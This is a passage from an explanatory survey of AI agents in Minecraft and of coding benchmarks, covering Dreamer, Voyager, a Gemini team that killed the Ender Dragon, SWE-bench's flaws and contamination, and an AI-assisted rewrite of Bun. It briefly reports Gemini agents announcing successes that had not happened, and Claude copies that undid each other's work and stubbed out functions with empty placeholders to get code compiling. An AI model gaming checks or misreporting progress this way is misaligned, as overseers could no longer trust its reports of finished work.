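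Baker and colleagues call their agent human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds, which seems fair for ten-minute games. But people were almost five times as likely to make the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. The agent had also practised for roughly 194,000 hours, or 22 years, longer than any of the people had.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

The third version of Dreamer, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, used no human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes three networks that learn together. The world model, a learned simulator, compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the result of an action, including any reward. An "actor" network chooses the actions, and a "critic" network estimates how much reward will follow.

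The agent plays the real game and stores what happens. Training then picks moments from this memory and lets the actor continue from them inside the world model for about 15 steps, which is less than a second of game time. The critic estimates the value of everything after that. The actor learns to maximize

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau}\, r_{t+\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is the discount, as in DQN. With this setting, a reward 17 seconds away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had no useful signal at the start of the game, even with a perfect critic. Dreamer instead received one point for the first of each of the 12 items in an episode, plus tiny adjustments for gaining or losing health.

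The agent also received exact counts of everything it carried and a record of which items it had already obtained, along with the image. It could craft items with single actions, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game, because an agent that varies its actions at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. Three other learning algorithms with the same advantages got no further than the iron pickaxe, so these advantages alone don't explain how the agent obtained diamonds.

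The team trained ten agents, each for about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they were finding a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes each. People who read only that all ten agents found a diamond could easily conclude that Dreamer mines diamonds reliably.

Dreamer 4 took the opposite approach, learning from 2,541 hours of OpenAI's recordings of contractors playing, with no practice in the game itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it this way because they wanted a method that would also suit robots, which can be dangerous when half-trained. A much larger world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which the team derived from events logged in the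 recordings. Finally, it practised inside the world model with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, notes that this world model is slower to run than earlier ones but accurate enough to replace real play during training.

The test consisted of 1,000 hour-long episodes with ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, and the agent saw only the screen. These are the percentages of episodes in which it obtained each item, next to those for the same agent before it practised in the world model:

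| Item | Dreamer 4 | Before practice |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Planks | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Stick | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Cobblestone | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Iron ore | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| Furnace | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| Iron ingot | 39.5% | 27.8% |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| Diamond | 0.7% | 0.0% |

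Practice greatly improved the agent's success with the late items but made little difference to the early ones, which it could already get by imitation. Even so, only about one in 40 episodes that produced an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond, compared with about one in four for OpenAI's agent. The world model's memory covers less than ten seconds and its picture of the inventory is sometimes unclear, which probably makes a long search underground harder.

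During the test, the agent also followed a plan that people had written, a fixed list of 25 instructions that started with ten logs and 20 planks and ended with "mine diamond". The 0.7% therefore measures how well it carried out that plan.

### Acting out a generated video

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mirror, one of the strongest trained agents of 2026. Its planner, a video model with 14 billion parameters, generates the next frames as they would look if a skilled player were at the controls. A second network predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames.

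The guesses are useless at first, but the network trains on what each action does in the game, so the agent gradually gets better at following the planner. If the agent gets stuck, for example because it has never mined a block, the planner keeps generating much the same frames until a random variation in the agent's actions happens to work. The agent then learns from that success. An agent exploring at random would have to stumble on the whole sequence of earlier actions before it could attempt the difficult step.

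Mirror obtained an iron pickaxe this way, without rewards or recorded key presses. Ryu and colleagues describe it as the first method to do so "through self-improvement alone". That is true of the network that controls the keys, but the planner had trained on 2,946 hours of video from OpenAI's Minecraft dataset, so the agent still learned what to do next from watching people. Another version was trained like Dreamer 4, on recorded key presses with no practice in the game. It obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4, which would put its success rate a little above 5%.

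Even at larger scales, it remains hard to train agents without human recordings. Ryu and colleagues mention Pan-4B, another agent from 2026, which trained on 500,000 hours of internet video and still needed 2,000 hours of video with recorded actions.

### Why the success rates do not form a trend

| System | Human data | Reward | Interface | Time per attempt | Diamond success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
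| MineRL winner (2019) | Recorded play with actions | Each new item, rising in value | Small image and item list; one-action crafting | 15 min | None in 100 attempts |
| Video PreTraining (2022) | 2,000 hours with actions, 70,000 hours of web video | Items towards a diamond pickaxe | Screen, keyboard and mouse | 10 min | Almost 20% (diamond pickaxe 2.5%) |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | None | One point for each of 12 items | Small image and exact inventory; one-action crafting, faster block breaking | 30 min | 0.4% |
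| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours with actions | Learned from events in the recordings | Screen, keyboard and mouse; fixed list of instructions | 60 min | 0.7% |
| Mirror, trained without play (2026) | Video and recorded actions | None | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Presumably 60 min, as for Dreamer 4 | About 5% |

The success rate peaked in 2022, fell by a factor of about 50 in 2023 and was still well below its peak in 2026. The later teams deliberately gave up either the human data or the practice in the game, both of which OpenAI's agent had relied on, so the lower rates are not evidence that the field went backwards.

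The gap is larger than it looks because the time limits differ. At a 20% success rate, six independent ten-minute attempts would produce at least one diamond 74% of the time, while Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts. That 0.7% is based on only seven successes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Even if the tests had been identical, this would be weak evidence that Dreamer 4 mines diamonds more often than DreamerV3.

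Comparisons under the same conditions are more useful, but they also need careful reading. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 far outperformed OpenAI's agent while using 100 times less data. They tested the version of OpenAI's agent that had learned only by imitation, and it never made even a wooden pickaxe in their test. The version that mined diamonds had also been trained with reinforcement learning in the game. The factor of 100 is based on all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found, but OpenAI kept only 70,000 hours after filtering, which would make the factor closer to 30.

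The comparison of computing requirements has a similar problem. Hafner and colleagues contrast DreamerV3's nine days on one graphics processor with nine days on 720 processors for OpenAI's agent. Those 720 processors were an older type, and according to Baker and colleagues, the OpenAI agent's nine days covered only the imitation stage. DreamerV3 still took far less computing to train, but the two runs didn't achieve the same thing.

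A forecaster in 2019 predicting when AI would mine a diamond in Minecraft could have been right with several dates, depending on the conditions. AI did this in 2020 with human demonstrations and simplified controls, in 2022 with a keyboard and mouse, in 2023 without human data, and in 2025 without practice in the game.

### How general these agents are

Baker and colleagues say their method "is general and could be applied to any domain", and suggest using it to teach agents to operate computers. That is plausible wherever people post plenty of video, but the researchers tested the method only in Minecraft. Their agent is narrow even within the game, because nobody can tell it what to do. A preliminary version that also received video captions responded to them only weakly.

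DreamerV3 has the best evidence of generality, though for a learning method rather than a trained model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that it outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The tasks include Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots, and a new agent was trained from scratch on each one. This is a much broader test than most learning algorithms get. But in the preprint's Atari results, DreamerV3 scored only 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, where a human player scored 4,753, and zero in Pitfall. The claim that it mined diamonds "out of the box" is fair for the algorithm's settings, but the team had adapted the Minecraft environment to make learning easier.

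Dreamer 4's most interesting result on generality is that its world model, which simulates the game, learned to predict what actions do in regions it had seen only in plain video. In one experiment, the team supplied recorded actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary part of the game, and plain video for the Nether and the End, which look completely different. In those two regions, the model's predictions still achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that recorded actions for the whole game would have brought. If this holds outside Minecraft, a small amount of expensive action data could let a model learn a lot from plain video. But no agent played in the Nether or the End during the experiment, and the agent that mined diamonds could accept only 20 kinds of instruction.

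Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror on 24 standard tasks outside Minecraft, where it came close to expert performance only when given an expert's plans. With generated plans it did worse, but still beat rival methods. They also tested it on vaguer Minecraft tasks that are hard to express as a reward, such as building a beautiful waterfall and taking a picture of it. After only five hours of play, Mirror beat every method that didn't use hand-written rules, but the team first had to train its planner further on human videos of each task.

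All these agents trained on Minecraft itself, unlike SIMA 2, which attempted short Minecraft tasks without having trained on the game. Faldor and colleagues observe that long tasks in this line of research mostly ended with items such as diamond tools. Their general-purpose model went much further and defeated the Ender Dragon.

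## General-purpose models that play Minecraft

The Gemini agents use a different method. A language model writes short programs that control the player and reads the results as text, so nobody has to train a network to press keys.

The programs usually run through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library. It lets them look up the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and carry out actions such as walking to a point, digging out a block or crafting an item. This skips much of what made the game hard for trained agents, because a language model can dig out a log with one line of code instead of holding down the attack button.

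### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built the best-known early agent of this kind around GPT-4, using a version that could read only text. They didn't train GPT-4 any further. The software around it repeats this cycle:

1. GPT-4 receives the player's inventory, health and surroundings, plus a list of tasks it has completed or failed. Its standing goal is to discover as many different things as possible, and it proposes a next task that shouldn't be too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
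2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt includes some ready-made control functions and the five most relevant programs from earlier in the game.
3. The program runs, and GPT-4 receives the game's messages and any errors. In one case, an error showed that no item called "acacia axe" exists, and GPT-4 changed the program to craft a wooden axe.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to do. After four failed rounds, the agent switches to another task.
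5. A program that worked goes into a skill library, where later programs can call it.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the methods Wang and colleagues compared it with. It needed six rounds on average to make a wooden tool, while AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose agent program, needed 92. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of its three runs. But the averages cover only three runs each, AutoGPT's results varied greatly, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods to Minecraft because they were designed for text tasks.

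The team also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks cut the number of items the agent found by 93%, mainly because some tasks are hopeless when attempted too early. Removing the check by the second copy of GPT-4 cut the number by 73%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4, the agent found less than a fifth as many items. This last comparison is the most relevant to forecasting because only the model that wrote the code changed.

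The skill library seems to have mattered less than the paper suggests. In a new world with an empty inventory, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts to obtain four kinds of item it had not made before, such as a compass and a bucket of lava. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12 but took roughly 30 rounds instead of 20, so the library mostly saved time on these tasks.

GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, but most of the harness was specific to Minecraft. People had decided that the agent needed a curriculum, a library and a checking step, and had written the basic control functions. GPT-4's knowledge of the game was also patchy. It sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which the game didn't have, and it tended to use cobblestone as fuel.

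### The dragon as a distant goal

Voyager's hardest milestone was a diamond tool. A year earlier, *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had set a much more distant target as one of its "moonshot" goals: killing the Ender Dragon after starting with nothing in a fresh world. MineDojo combines more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks with a large archive of videos, wiki pages and forum posts for agents to learn from.

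Killing the Ender Dragon takes a player through all three of Minecraft's regions. In the Nether, the player has to kill blazes for the rods that make blaze powder. Tall monsters called Endermen drop ender pearls. A pearl and some blaze powder make an Eye of Ender, and the player uses these eyes to find an underground stronghold and open the portal inside it. The portal leads to the End, where crystals on tall pillars keep healing the dragon.

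In 2022, AI agents were a long way from killing the Ender Dragon. Fan and colleagues trained an agent with rewards from a model that compared game footage with a written goal. The better version killed a spider in 80% of attempts but never killed an Enderman, while an agent trained with a hand-written reward killed one in 0.3% of attempts. In 2025, after Dreamer had collected diamonds, Scientific American reported that Jeff Clune, who had worked on OpenAI's Video PreTraining, considered the dragon an even bigger target for AI.

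### Four agents and one paragraph of instructions

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues reported that a team of four agents had reached that target. Each was a copy of Google's general-purpose coding agent, running Gemini 4 Argon on its own cloud machine with the tools it uses for software work. Their one-paragraph objective was to defeat the dragon, beginning at the world's starting point, by any means within the rules of survival mode. It left them to decide how to share the work.

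The agents' other instructions, which were the same as for any environment, were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. A short description explained how to run code and where to find Mineflayer's documentation but contained no game strategy. A fifth agent watched for cheating and never played.

The agents built their own versions of several things people had designed for Voyager. They kept 42 helper functions available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a function with the fix appears in 655 programs by all four agents. Faldor and colleagues describe such behaviour as emergent, which is only partly right, because the general instructions asked for reusable tools and shared notes. Still, researchers did much less work specific to Minecraft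 than in 2023, and the model completed a much longer task.

The agents also had access to web search, but they probably didn't use it to look up strategies. None of their programs in the game made a network request, and they never mentioned a web source in chat. This evidence is indirect, because an agent could have searched without using a game program. Whether they searched may not matter much, since the model had already learned about the game from its training data.

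### From the first portal to the dragon

Ten minutes into the run, an agent named janesick proposed a division of labour. Another agent, auratian, replied within a minute with a different plan, and the team soon settled into roles. They made iron tools, found diamonds and, after 1 hour and 42 minutes, lit a portal to the Nether.

Some of the agents built shelters two blocks high to get ender pearls. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and can't get under the roof, so the agents could attack it from inside. They had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. It took more than six hours to bring back blaze powder. Janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball destroyed another pile of dropped items.

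Janesick then located the stronghold by triangulation. An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. Janesick threw two from different places and recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds, which gave a starting point *p* and a direction *u* for each. Seen from above, the two lines cross where

$$p_1 + t_1 u_1 = p_2 + t_2 u_2$$

This gives one equation for each map coordinate, with two unknown distances, *t*₁ and *t*₂, so a program can solve for them directly. The first line started at (17.5, −164.5), and the calculated crossing point was (432, −1376), about 1,280 metres away. The portal room was 43 metres from that point.

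The team nearly lost all twelve eyes on the way there, when auratian drowned while carrying them. A player who dies in survival mode comes back to life, but their items stay where they died and vanish after a few minutes. The other agents sent the location and the deadline to bulicame, which was nearby and picked up the eyes with two and a half minutes left. The team opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

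The End took about as long as everything before it. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, they wrote rules for one another, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped into the void so that the region would be empty, unload and reset.

After about 21 hours, auratian finally pointed out that the crystals were restoring the dragon's health. It also worked out that the agents could reach them by stacking dirt beside each pillar. The agents took another 4 hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. Anyone who has read a guide to this fight knows what the crystals do. The team spent nearly eight hours in the End before acting on this, which suggests that a model can have a relevant fact in its training data and still fail to use it when it is needed.

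The agents' own reports weren't always accurate. One of auratian's programs announced a success that hadn't happened, and auratian retracted it two minutes later. Janesick's player burned to death and one second later announced that it was back with twelve portions of blaze powder, which another agent flagged. The server's log records that the team killed the dragon, so the evidence for the kill doesn't depend on the agents' messages.

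The team died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player, though some deaths were deliberate. Errors ended 22% of the programs. An agent with one life would have failed on the first day, so the run is mainly evidence of persistence and recovery. Many jobs allow retries like this, but many others do not.

Faldor and colleagues compare the agents' 27 hours and 14 minutes with a median of 45 hours for people who finish the game. But there were four players, so the total was 109 player-hours. A program was running for about 40% of that time, or 44 player-hours, and the agents spent the rest reading results and writing code.

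Playing until the dragon died cost an estimated $520 at Gemini's introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives $810, but that figure also includes the watching agent and a day of play after the win.

A single run can't show how reliable the set-up is, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. It was the first launch they tried, so they didn't leave out earlier failures. But even a set-up that succeeds only one time in five could have succeeded on its first launch. The game was also on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.

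### What it is worth to see through rock

In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps an agent to know, as the Gemini agents did, about blocks hidden behind rock. They built a version of the game in which the same agent can play the same worlds under either of two rules. Under one, its tools have data only on things the player has seen or touched. Under the other, they have data on every block the server has loaded around the player, as Mineflayer does. Each run lasted an hour of game time, and the game paused while the model generated its response.

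| Test | Only what the player has seen | All loaded blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond, three smaller models | 32–40% | 76–94% |
| Obtaining obsidian, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12% | 82% |
| Entering the Nether, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0% | 52% |
| Separate stages with nothing hidden, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 148 of 150 | 149 of 150 |
| Separate stages with a hidden target, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 41 of 150 | 125 of 150 |

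The extra information made a very large difference where the agent had something to find and almost none elsewhere. Doubling the time limit raised DeepSeek's diamond rate only from 32% to 46%. People with the same limited information and tools completed the diamond stage in 22 of 30 attempts, twice as often as the model, so the task was feasible.

Even in the restricted condition, the player sees in all directions at once, including in the dark, and the software correctly names every visible block. When Yi and colleagues narrowed the view to roughly what a screen shows, DeepSeek found a diamond in only 10% of runs.

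The Gemini team had diamonds within two hours, probably in part because its agents could see blocks through rock. Yi and colleagues' results don't show that the team would have failed without this help. They didn't test Gemini 4 Argon, and their agents played alone for one hour, while the Gemini team had four players and no time limit. Seeing buried blocks also helped little during the 14 hours in the End, but there the agents could read the dragon's internal state, including its current phase of behaviour, which human players can't do.

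### Playing from the picture

*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that had to play from images. Tasks that depend on special knowledge of Minecraft were removed, so the benchmark usefully complements a run in which such knowledge helped a great deal. The remaining tasks require one to four linked steps, some of which the instructions leave out. For example, a model might have to work out that it needs a tool before it can mine a certain block. Each attempt lasts three minutes.

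Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 18 models, completed 78% of one-step tasks, 33% of two-step tasks, 21% of three-step tasks and 12% of four-step tasks. If it had an independent 78% chance of completing each step, it would have completed 37% of the four-step tasks, so working out the missing steps or keeping track of them evidently added to the difficulty. Navigation failures were the most common. Ju and colleagues tested models only up to early 2026, and newer ones such as Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra could score much higher.

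A less formal test provides some evidence on Astra. In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, streamed a 141-hour Minecraft run by GPT-6 Astra. The model's notes from the stream, quoted by the technology site Beebom, suggest that it played from the image on the screen. In one, it reminded itself that a tall green thing ahead was sugar cane and not a creeper, a monster that explodes. Another mentions chasing "dark pink pixels", which were pigs.

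Astra built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes, then collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls. A creeper blew up the chest where Astra had stored them, and Astra spent the next several hours farming potatoes.

Milestone counts can be a very poor guide to how much work remains. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* lists 24 milestones, only four of them after the ender pearl, which makes Astra look almost finished. But two of those four are entering the End and killing the dragon, which took the Gemini team half its run. Astra also had only three pearls, while the Gemini team used twelve.

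### Was it the first?

A general-purpose model had killed the dragon before the Gemini run. Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects that reported doing so in September. In one, the developer AI Bengineering used a single agent based on Claude Opus 5. The agent took 3 hours and 56 minutes, died once and cost about $93, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The other, by a developer named Malde, combined a planner with a model that selects actions.

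| Run | Interface | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bengineering, Claude Opus 5 | 37 ready-made Minecraft tools | Normal difficulty | Dragon killed in 3 h 56 min, one death |
| Malde | Planner and action-selection model | Fixed world chosen for speedruns, Peaceful difficulty | Dragon killed |
| Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra | Apparently the picture on screen | 141 hours | Six blaze rods, three ender pearls |
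| Google DeepMind, four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Their own JavaScript programs, text in reply | Random world, Easy difficulty | Dragon killed in 27 h 14 min, 605 deaths |

The Gemini paper makes a narrower claim than most headlines do. It claims the first complete playthrough by AI agents that used only the standard Mineflayer library, with no world scouted in advance and no other game-specific tools written by people. That claim is plausible, and the paper qualifies it with "to our knowledge". Without those conditions, it would be false if AI Bengineering's report of an earlier playthrough by a Claude agent is accurate. The Claude agent reportedly played at a higher difficulty than the Gemini agents, finished in about a seventh of the time and died far less often.

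The Claude agent needed only 388 tool calls, while the Gemini agents ran 2,783 programs. The Claude agent's 37 tools probably explain much of this gap. A tool that mines a named kind of block, for example, can also find the block and walk to it, so part of the skill comes from the person who wrote the tool. The models also differ, so we can't tell from the two runs how much of the gap comes from the tools. The difference between the projects is one of degree, because Mineflayer is itself a game-specific tool written by people.

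Vals AI also claimed a record, saying that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any earlier AI system. Astra's run came after an update that Mojang, the game's developer, released on 15 September, the day of AI Bengineering's dragon kill. The claim could be right only if it refers to a narrower category, such as general-purpose models that play from the screen image.

### How the wording decides the forecast

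Before these runs, researchers mostly described killing the dragon as very hard without saying when they expected an AI to do it. The word "moonshot" suggests a distant goal, but it can't be scored as a forecast without a date or probability. A reader who took it to mean decades would have been badly wrong.

Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, do produce probabilities, but for a much more specific question, whether an AI would finish a random world in under ten minutes. Neither the Gemini run, which took 163 times that long, nor the Claude run, which took 24 times that long, would count.

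The human record for a random world is just under seven minutes, so a ten-minute limit demands play close to the best in the world. The price of such a contract says very little about whether an AI can finish the game at all. An AI that finishes within ten minutes has also finished the game, so

$$P(\text{finishes in under ten minutes}) \le P(\text{finishes at any speed})$$

A trader could have given the first event 3% and the second 95% without contradiction. It would be a mistake to read the low price as doubt that an AI would ever kill the dragon, or to treat the Gemini run as a defeat for people who had bet on "no".

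The same events answer differently worded questions in different ways:

| Question | Answer from the runs of September and October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has an AI agent killed the Ender Dragon? | Yes, in September |
| Has one done so in a random world, without ready-made tools beyond Mineflayer? | Yes, in October |
| Has one done so from the picture, with a keyboard and mouse? | Not in any of these runs |
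| Has one done so in a random world in under ten minutes? | No |
| Can one do so in most attempts? | Unknown, since the Gemini result is a single run |

If someone in 2022 had predicted that an AI would first kill the dragon in 2030, the 2026 runs would have come four years earlier than predicted, or two years later if the prediction had been 2024. A forecast about an agent with a human player's view and controls would still be unresolved.

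The runs should still raise the probability of a ten-minute finish somewhat, because they show that a model can handle the planning. The remaining obstacle is mostly speed. The median Gemini program ran for 33.5 seconds, so each player could run about 18 such programs in ten minutes if the model spent no time thinking between them. A narrow system trained only for speedruns might reach ten minutes before a general-purpose model that stops to write code. The market would then resolve to "yes", but the result would be very weak evidence of how general AI has become.

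## Coding

The Gemini agents finished Minecraft by writing thousands of short programs. Coding also provides some of the most detailed measurements of general-purpose models, and the tasks have become much larger. In 2021 researchers asked models to write single functions a few lines long. By 2026 one engineer could supervise copies of a model while they translated a program of more than half a million lines. As the tasks grew, the results became harder to check, so some of the most impressive numbers are also the least certain.

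### Single functions and contest problems

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI language model specialized in code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks. Each task briefly describes what a function should do. Software runs the model's function on test cases, and it counts as correct if it passes all of them.

Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks. GPT-3, the best-known general-purpose model of the time, solved almost none, and another language model, GPT-J, solved 11.4%, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). So in 2021, a language model needed special training on code to be very useful for programming.

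Researchers often let a model try several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them work. The chance that a random selection of *k* programs includes a working one is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two out of ten programs work, for example, a selection of three includes a working one 53% of the time.

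*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists the largest Codex model as solving 28.8% of tasks with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Codex, it would have solved about 97% of them with ten attempts. It solved less than half that many, so some tasks must have been easy for Codex, and it must have almost never solved others. Benefiting from a hundred attempts also requires picking out the program that works, which is easy with test cases and can be very hard without them. By late 2023, an open model with 34 billion parameters solved 69.5% on the first attempt.

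Contest problems are harder because the programmer has to find an algorithm as well as write it down. DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, wrote complete programs from long problem descriptions, whereas Codex handled simple tasks with short solutions, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022). DeepMind trained AlphaCode on 715 GB of public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, the model generated a huge number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted a handful of the rest.

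*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports an average ranking in the top 54.3% across ten programming contests on Codeforces, so slightly more than half of the contestants did better. AlphaCode's estimated ranking in single contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. People also quote a figure of the top 28%. According to *Programming Is Hard* (2022), that figure comes from converting the results into a Codeforces rating and comparing it with the ratings of everyone who had entered a contest in the previous six months, so the 54.3% is the more direct measurement. AlphaCode was a narrow system, built for problems with a precise statement and an automatic judge.

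### Repairs to real projects

Programmers spend much of their time changing software that already exists. *SWE-bench* (2023) turned this into a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, a report of a bug or a request for a feature, that the project's developers had already resolved. The scoring works like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
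2. The model edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. Software runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved.
4. Software also runs tests that passed before the change, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

In SWE-bench, a model must fix a real GitHub issue, and the fix counts only if every test passes. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45. Though general-purpose, it beat SWE-Llama, a model trained for this kind of work. Two years earlier, a specialized model had been far ahead of a general-purpose one at coding.

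Some of the original problems were unfair, for example because the issue was too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The leading score on this set had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The 1.96% and 80.9% scores come from different sets of problems, and the later set leaves out many of the unfair ones. That can't explain much of the gain, because even if all 45 problems that Claude 2 solved had been among the later set's 500, its score would have been only 9%. Better harnesses probably contributed too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026.

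### What flawed tests do to the trend

OpenAI's February 2026 post also explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on Verified. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct work. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original developers had resolved three issues at once. The tests check all three, but the problem statement describes only one.

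The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, not to Verified as a whole. But 82 broken problems out of 500 are enough to distort the trend near the top. If nobody could pass those problems honestly, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The leading score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like a slowdown because it removed only a quarter of the remaining failures. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same gain removed more than two thirds of the failures that could be removed.

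Contamination, by contrast, raises scores because the model has seen the test material during training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't mention, and correctly identified the later version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models for signs of contamination. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled fixes.

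Because of these two effects, the same score can be read in a wide range of ways. A model that scored 80.9% solved about 97% of the sound problems if it passed none of the flawed ones, but only 89% if it passed 31 of them. In neither case is the slow rise in late 2025 evidence that coding ability had levelled off.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and that a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

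The scores themselves suggest that something was wrong. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but the pipeline counted only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The minimum is 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes, but the pipeline found only about 30 of these. To pass the others, models presumably guessed unstated requirements or had seen the original solution.

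Still, broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, this would explain only 34 of the 57 points, using the engineers' higher count. At least 23 points came from tasks the audit didn't find broken. The improvement is real, but its exact speed can't be read from the chart.

Human maintainers may reject code that passes tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief secondary summary, reports that they reject half of the changes that pass SWE-bench because of code quality and project conventions. If that figure holds, an 80% score would mean about 40% of issues are resolved to a maintainer's satisfaction.

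### A whole project in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and his team kept having to fix leaks and crashes caused by memory mistakes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

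The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out when the program could safely release each piece of memory.
2. After a trial with three files, the copies translated all 1,448. One copy wrote the Rust version of a file, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once.
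3. The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and none of it worked. The compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. The copies divided these among themselves.
4. The copies ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until everything passed on all six platforms. The test suite makes about a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes.

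Sumner had to intervene several times. Some copies ran commands that undid other copies' work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He corrected the instructions and let the copies redo the work instead of repairing the code by hand.

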